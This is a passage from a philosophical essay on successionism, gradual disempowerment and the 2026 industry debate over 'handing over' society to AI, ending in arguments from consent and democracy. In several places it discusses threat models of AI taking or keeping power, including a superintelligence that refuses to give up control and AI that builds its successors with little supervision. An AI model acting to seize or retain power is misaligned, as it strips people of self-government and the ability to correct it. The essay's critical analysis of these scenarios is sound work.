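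The argument's drawback is that it depends on God. An atheist can agree that dignity doesn't depend on ability, but she needs another reason for giving it to all humans and only to them. Thomas Aquinas counted angels as persons because they have reason and will, so the Catholic tradition doesn't limit personhood to humans, although a Catholic would say that engineers can't make a soul.

Shannon Vallor and Samuel look for a humanism that needs neither God nor a fixed picture of what people are. Samuel concedes to the successionists that nobody should expect human beings to look the same in a thousand or a million years. She thinks classical humanism has no good way to decide which changes to accept, because it starts from a blueprint of the ideal human. Vallor considers blueprint humanism naive and borrows the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea that human beings have to make themselves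 and are never finished. In *The AI Mirror*, she worries that AI will present our past as if it were our future, because it learns from records of what people have already done.

Pico also thought that humans have no fixed nature, and he comes near the start of the history that Samuel traces to Kurzweil. But Pico wanted Adam to use his freedom to climb towards the angels, so in his view there was a best direction, and some people were further along it than others. Pluralists like Samuel and Vallor think there are many good ways to be human and don't rank them from lower to higher.

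A humanist with a blueprint, for example, might say that a cochlear implant brings a deaf child closer to what a human should be. A pluralist has no such standard, and would ask whether the implant gives the child more ways to live, and whether people without one can still go to school and find work in sign language. She could welcome the implant and still oppose a world in which everyone had to have one. Applied to enhancement in general, her view rules out a good deal, including the pressure to upgrade that would make coexistence a sham.

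It is less clear that pluralism can rule out successors. If there is no blueprint for being human, a successionist can ask why an upload, or an AI that grew up among people, isn't another way of being human. Vallor could appeal to the form of life that she thinks gives rise to morality, but that is itself a small blueprint. Pluralists may have to either accept a rough outline of the human in order to exclude machines, or judge each newcomer on its merits.

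In *What's driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), Vallor also says that social media and other technologies have left people lonelier, more tired and less able to trust each other. She sees contempt for humanity as a symptom of this, though its supporters pass it off as a more enlightened attitude. According to Nautilus, she is also alarmed at how the technology industry spreads a debased picture of human beings. The same article quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, who said in 2023 that humanity may be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence".

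Hinton has warned about this possibility ever since, so he probably made the remark out of fear, not contempt. The claim that lonely people are more attracted to successionism than others would need evidence, and a lonely person's argument can still be a good one. But rebuilding institutions and local networks of care, as Vallor wants, seems worth doing whatever its effect on the popularity of transhumanism.

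### Who has counted as human?

Critical posthumanists such as Rosi Braidotti object to all these defences of humanity because people who spoke for "the human" have usually had a particular kind of human in mind. The French revolutionaries declared the Rights of Man and of the Citizen in 1789 but did not let women vote. They ignored the Declaration of the Rights of Woman that Olympe de Gouges wrote in response in 1791, and guillotined her two years later for her political writings. In 1906 the Bronx Zoo displayed Ota Benga, a man from the Congo, in its monkey house.

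The Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter argued in 2003 that Western thinkers had treated one local idea of what it is to be human, which she calls "Man", as if it were humanity itself. If she is right, a movement that asks everybody to join Team Human should expect some people to ask who decides who counts as human. The question is also practical, because a law that protected "natural" humans from enhanced ones would need a test for who is natural, and officials have used such tests cruelly before.

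But people excluded from "humanity" have seldom wanted to give up the idea. In the 1780s British abolitionists wore a medallion showing an enslaved man in chains with the words "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" In 1968 striking sanitation workers in Memphis carried signs that read "I Am a Man". Both groups thought the idea of humanity was good and that their opponents applied it falsely. This history is a reason to be generous about who counts, perhaps even towards machines if they turn out to be conscious, but it does not support a future without people.

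Michel Foucault imagined "man" vanishing like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea. He found this a relief, because somebody could then draw a different face. Kirsch replies that somebody can do so only if people still exist.

The critical posthumanists' objection can also be made against successionists. When Moravec calls machines "our" children, and Sutton says that people should take pride in them, they speak for many people who had no part in making the machines. Today's language models learn mostly from English text, and a few companies, mostly in California, decide how the models behave. If these companies' machines inherited the Earth in humanity's name, a small and unusual group of people would once again have stood in for everyone.

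## Is handing decisions to AI a step towards replacement, and who may decide?

A few companies could settle humanity's future, without anyone dying or going childless, by building AI systems that made the important decisions for everyone and that nobody could remove from that role. In autumn 2026 the heads of several AI companies said they did not want this, and some hinted that a rival did. Their dispute is hard to follow because people used "handing over control" to mean both letting an AI write software and letting one govern the world.

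### Tasks, government and existence

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly reach, and then to reach them reliably. A town council that wants more pensioners to get to the hospital might ask an AI to redraw the bus routes. This delegates a task, because the council set the goal and can reject the new routes. If an AI decides whether the town should spend its money on buses or on a school, and no election can overrule it, the townspeople have handed over government, even if they are still healthy and have excellent buses. Replacement happens only if no people live in the town any more and only machines remain.

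Control also comes in levels. An airline passenger gives up control of the plane but still chooses where to fly, and Chin and colleagues point out that losing control at a low level doesn't necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. They add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If automated trading threw the food supply into chaos, for example, people would go hungry even though no AI was in charge.

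The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three ways AIs could disempower humanity. They could dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by making it harder for them to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the main role in deciding humanity's future. A kind AI government might give people everything else they wanted but no say in humanity's future.

Another philosopher, Sven Nyholm, objects that control over others is not always good, since slavery is a form of it. If AIs were conscious, this would be a strong reason not to keep them as tools. But people can govern themselves without owning anyone, so it doesn't follow that they should let AIs govern them.

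### How could people lose influence without deciding to?

Jan Kulveit, who also wrote about why successionist ideas spread, and five co-authors describe a way in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They start from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The argument runs roughly as follows:

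1. AI systems learn to do most work better and more cheaply than people.
2. Firms and governments that use AI in place of people outcompete those that don't.
3. Institutions stop needing people's work, so people can no longer put pressure on them by withholding it.
4. Institutions drift towards goals that don't serve people, and their influence on law and culture weakens the controls that remain, such as elections.
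5. People end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", in words that Chin and colleagues quote from the paper.

Competition could lead people to hand decisions to AI even if no AI seizes power or wants it. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, gives an example in *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay that presents his own views, not the company's. He imagines a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts, invest its money and manufacture its products, all better than human rivals who use AI as an aid. If human managers only slow such a company down, they have a strong incentive to "take their hands off the wheel".

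Strikes could put much less pressure on governments if AI did most of the work. In rich countries, income taxes and social security contributions supply about half of government revenue. As a rough calculation, a government that collects 100 billion a year, half of it from people's work, would lose 5 billion if a tenth of the workforce went on strike for a year. If people's jobs brought in only 2 billion, the same strike would cost the government 0.2 billion, which it could ignore.

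Oil has already made some governments independent of their citizens. Equatorial Guinea's rulers grew rich from it in the 1990s, while most people there stayed poor. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. This suggests a government that no longer needs its people may still serve them if it already had strong institutions.

Elections may therefore keep working for longer than the argument implies. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians seek their support because they vote. Kulveit and his co-authors could answer that votes count because human soldiers, police officers and officials act on the result, and might disobey a government that ignored it. An automated state's machines would not disobey in this way unless somebody had built them to obey the courts.

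Nobody has been replaced by the end of the argument, and people might live for centuries on what the machines produced. Replacement would follow only if AI-run firms later outbid people for land, food and energy until people could no longer feed themselves or raise children. A law that reserved enough farmland and energy for human use would prevent this for as long as somebody enforced it.

Kulveit and his co-authors want researchers to measure how much influence people are losing, and want societies to limit AI's influence and strengthen people's. A government could, for instance, keep human judges and legislators, and give every citizen AI company shares that cannot be sold. If the argument is right, it should act early, because people can insist on such rights most effectively while governments still need their work. Countries would also have to agree on limits, since a country that kept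 human managers might fall behind others that replaced them with AI.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to pace their progress. Sam Altman responded on 14 September that losing control of the future to AI would be unacceptable and that "we are unapologetically on Team Humanity", as Attack of the Fanboy's *Sam Altman Warns AI Could 'Lose Control' or Concentrate Power* reports. He also saw a danger in one person or company using a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. He said that by pacing he did not mean stopping, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

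Altman has not always sounded like this. In 2017 he wrote about people merging with machines, and in February 2026 he told Forbes that he ultimately wanted to hand the leadership of OpenAI to an AI. "I should be the most willing to do that," he said, according to *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI* (Agarwal, 2026). He can consistently want an AI to run a company but not a society. But if every large company followed his example, the result would be the economy that his employee Ball warns about.

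Ball first gave his essay as a lecture at Harvard on 22 October. His "silent consensus" was the belief, common in the industry but seldom stated openly, that humans will lose their primacy. He defended what he called "human chauvinism", arguing that humanity is justified in keeping control because it built civilisation, even if AIs join the conversation. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* agrees with his aim but finds his remedies unattractive, since restricting knowledge of AI to a trusted few could leave companies such as OpenAI with a monopoly. The second danger Altman named was this kind of concentration of power.

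The writer Ruxandra Teslo's essay *Handing over humanity* (11 November 2026) brought the word "handover" to a wider public. She uses it for a future in which humanity survives in comfort but a godlike AI decides where civilisation is going, and calls the belief in such a future "handoverism". Her main source, an unnamed man who builds AI at one of the large companies, told her that this was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence existed. His remark shows that the view exists inside the industry and that people may expect a handover without wanting one, but one conversation can't show how common the view is.

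Teslo also quotes Scott Alexander, who seems to favor letting a godlike AI choose its own direction if the people who built it were satisfied that it was fully aligned. He asks why they should not just prompt it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, and she asks what role the consent of most of humanity would play. Better tests could address her doubt about benevolence, but even a perfect test would not answer her question about consent.

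Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, rejected a gradual handover at The New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Altman said that preventing such a handover would mean dealing with competitive pressure and with both accidental and intentional transfers of control. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that, when asked whether Anthropic's approach was safe, he said he didn't know. Anthropic expected to begin trading on the stock market the next day, so Altman was casting doubt on a rival when investors were paying close attention.

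On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, said "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Two days earlier, a mathematician had announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and Wang took this as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. He called it lazy to believe that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is how to build it safely. He wanted technology that gives all humans more agency, and said this would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

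On 25 November the news site Axios reported that executives at other companies were pushing back against a view inside Anthropic. According to unnamed sources cited in Yeni Şafak's summary, *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, some employees associated with Amodei agree that humans will and should safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed this, saying Amodei has always supported human control and the company trains Claude to preserve it. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has also rejected the reported silent consensus.

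Ball did speak to Axios on the record. In remarks quoted by NDTV Profit, he called handover "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles" and added that not everyone who holds this view thinks handover would be good. He works for a competitor, and his remark is about AI safety circles in general. The only document is an internal slide that comes from a lawsuit. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan wrote on it about a vision of a better world, adding in brackets "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide is several years old and the phrase may be a joke, so it is weak evidence of what the company plans now.

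Amodei answered the same day in a post that NDTV Profit printed in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will" to AI. Defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but thinks that even if it were true, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He wrote that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

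Amodei then distinguished governing the world from doing particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks automating tasks is often desirable and will save many lives, but he lists exceptions. AI that builds its own successors with too little supervision may improve faster than people can control. Some uses may destroy jobs so quickly that it would be right to slow or stop them. People may also prefer to do some things themselves even when a machine does them better. He would leave such cases to society, governments, companies and individual consumers rather than to any single decision-maker.

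His denial fits his published essays, which call for democratic control of AI. But he was describing his own views, so the denial does not contradict the Axios report, whose sources were describing the views of some of his staff.

### Do the companies' plans match their words?

Amodei accused some rival chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He wrote that they repeat slogans about human agency but sell products much like Anthropic's, which automate more and more. To show that he was serious, he cited Anthropic's refusal to let its existing models be used in autonomous weapons, at some risk to the company. That refusal is real evidence that he will give up business for a principle, but weapons are a narrow case.

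Wang rejects a handover to AI, but he expects AI to surpass people in every field and finds it hard to imagine humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than we are. If such an AI exists and people can't control it, they will not be in charge, whether or not anyone approved of that. Anyone who shares his expectations has to stop companies from building it or find a means of control that he struggles to imagine. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* notes that Wang does not say whether Meta itself is on the default path he criticises. In a follow-up post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he said that the path is not inevitable. He also said that Meta had delayed a model for months and wanted every company to spend most of its computing power on serving customers instead of on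 self-improving AI. This would slow the arrival of an AI that people can't control, but it would not settle what they should do when it arrived.

Altman has the same difficulty because he ruled out stopping, and competition makes it worse. Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

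The difficulty for Amodei's position is that handing enough tasks to AI can amount to handing over government. Suppose an official has to approve an AI's decisions on welfare claims. With 100 claims in an eight-hour day, she has almost five minutes for each. With 10,000, she has less than three seconds, so the AI is making the decisions even though she signs them all. Amodei could reply that what matters is that elected legislators still write the welfare rules. This is a good reply as long as they understand the rules. But if AIs also drafted the laws, advised the legislators and ran the economy they were meant to regulate, people could lose control of government without anyone voting to hand it over.

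*Obsolete* raises the problem that highly capable AI may arrive before the institutions that are supposed to govern it. Amodei told CBS in September that some kind of joint governance by democratic countries might be the right direction, and that it would take years. He has also written that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses" could exist as early as 2027.

Alexander complained in July that nobody has a plan for AI going well. His *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) presents an attempt at one by the AI Futures Project's forecasters. The plan depends on the United States and China regulating AI together, and it describes year by year, up to 2040, what would happen if America made only good choices. Few governments do that, but readers can at least see what the plan requires and object to it.

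It would be unfair to call the companies hypocritical merely because they lack a complete answer to a new problem. Governments set targets for cutting carbon emissions before they knew how to meet them. But those targets were meant to reduce a danger. The companies are creating one by building these machines, and they could wait until they had an answer.

### The argument from consent

Suppose a company did have a plan, and could show that a handover or even a full succession would make the future better. There would still be an argument against going ahead:

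1. Succession or a permanent handover would change everyone's life in a way that nobody could undo.
2. Nobody may impose such a change on people who have not agreed to it, even for the sake of a better outcome.
3. No company has everyone's agreement.
4. So no company may bring about succession or a permanent handover.

Medicine already requires consent. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would save her life. Amodei accepts the same principle for government, since he would not trade self-determination for better decisions. A customer who pays for a chatbot's help with her letters has not consented to a decision about the future of humanity.

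The newsletter *Obsolete* argues that if Amodei wants legitimate democratic processes to govern AI, those processes should first decide whether anyone builds a machine that can replace all human labour. It doubts that any public would choose this, or would allow AI to improve itself. It accepts that individuals may hand particular decisions to machines that make them better than people do, but objects to a tiny group making that choice for everyone, permanently.

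A defender of the companies can answer that nobody voted on the printing press, electricity or the internet, which changed the lives of people who never agreed to them, and that there would be no inventions if inventors needed everyone's consent. Consent therefore can't be necessary for every large change. But people could refuse electricity, as many Amish do, and governments could regulate it afterwards. The case for requiring consent grows stronger as a change becomes harder to avoid or reverse, and succession would be impossible to reverse.

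Giving up self-government can be a great loss even for people who become rich. Ezra Klein, in *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, a Bulgarian translation of his New York Times article, asks Americans to imagine a red button that would let China overtake them so completely in science, industry and wealth that Americans could barely understand what happens at the frontier. In return, they would get new medicines, cheap energy and more money than ever, but they could never take control back. Klein then replaces China with AI. Someone who would refuse the first offer needs a reason to accept the second. She might say that an AI would have no national interests, but she would have to be sure that it had no other interests that conflicted with hers.

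Yoshua Bengio told CNBC that a "fringe" of the technology elite wants AI to replace humans, according to Futurism's *Intelligence gives power. So who's going to control that power?* He told Jacobin that trying to build machines that are superior to us and pursue their own wishes, not ours, should be a crime. He compared the law he wanted with bans on human cloning.

A free country can't punish people for hoping that machines will inherit the Earth, or for publishing arguments like Derek Shiller's. It can punish them for endangering others, as it does drunk drivers who get home without hitting anyone. Teslo reports that many people in San Francisco put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 10% chance of killing everyone amounts to 830 million expected deaths, and no other industry could lawfully impose such a risk. A law against imposing it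 would be harder to write than Bengio's comparison with cloning suggests, because legislators would have to define which machines are too powerful, whereas everyone knows what a cloned baby is. Many builders would sincerely deny that their machine met the definition.

### Could a vote settle it?

Polls suggest that Americans would not vote for a race to superintelligence. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said that superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so similar results from other pollsters would make these findings more credible. According to Rodriguez, two thirds of Americans think that AI is moving too fast.

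Neither figure measures what people think of succession. A man may want AI to slow down because he fears losing his job, and have no opinion about who should inhabit the Earth in 2150. Others might accept artificial heirs if they were sure the machines were conscious and kind. To find out, pollsters would have to describe a peaceful inheritance and a comfortable life under an AI government, and ask about each separately.

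In *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (The Intrinsic Perspective, 2026), Erik Hoel argues that Americans and their elected representatives should act now to take power over AI away from the companies. He notes that the passengers of Flight 93 voted before they fought the hijackers on 11 September 2001. That vote could fairly bind everyone on board, because nobody could leave and doing nothing would also have decided the matter for all of them.

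No majority, however large, could fairly force everyone else to be childless so that machines could succeed humanity. If 99% of people voted for humanity to die out and leave the world to machines, 83 million would still have voted against. Democracies let majorities override minorities on taxes and roads partly because the losers keep their basic rights and can try again at the next election. People who lost a vote on succession would lose a basic right and have no later chance to reverse the result.

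Handing over government is a harder case because people who live together need a common government. If 99% wanted an AI to run the country, the rest could not keep their old government. They might have no stronger complaint than people who lose an ordinary vote on a constitution, but only if the country could later dismiss the AI. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person may not sell himself into slavery, because the principle of freedom can't require that he be free not to be free. People who voted to give up voting permanently would be surrendering their freedom in a similar way, and their children's freedom as well.

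A permanent handover to AI would let humanity survive, but it would impose one generation's choice on later humans, perhaps billions of them, who would live under a government they had not chosen and could not remove. Peaceful extinction would not do this to later humans, because if everyone now alive chose to be the last generation, none would exist.

No single country can consent on behalf of humanity either. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote for succession would leave out 96% of the people affected. Americans have a much clearer right to refuse, since a country that bans superintelligence within its borders deprives its neighbours of nothing they were entitled to. But a ban would protect Americans only if other countries adopted one too.

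### Does a ban also decide for future people?

A successionist can also use the argument from consent against a ban on superintelligence. If today's voters passed one, people born in 2100 would have had no say in it, but they would grow up without the machines and perhaps without the cures and discoveries the machines would have brought.

This is true, so no policy is neutral between generations. But a ban keeps open the option of building AI later. People in 2100 could repeal it as long as the necessary knowledge and factories had survived, whereas they could not remove a superintelligence that refused to give up power.

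Repealing a ban would come too late for people who had died during it of diseases that AI might have cured. Andreessen objects to any delay for this reason. These people have as good a claim to a say as anyone, but a ban need not stop all medical uses of AI. Rodriguez points out that companies could stop building more powerful systems while people kept using the existing ones, and she thinks the existing ones could transform medicine. A more powerful system might still have found some cures sooner, but a sick person's claim to treatment does not entitle them, or a company acting for them, to risk other people's lives against their will.

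A ban can also stay in force after the reasons for it are gone, since governments often keep old laws out of habit. Thomas Jefferson held that the earth belongs to the living, and suggested to James Madison in 1789 that every constitution and law should expire after nineteen years. Legislators could put a similar expiry clause into a ban on superintelligence, so that each generation would have to decide whether to renew it. They could put the same clause into a handover of power to AI, but it would work only if the AI agreed to give power back.
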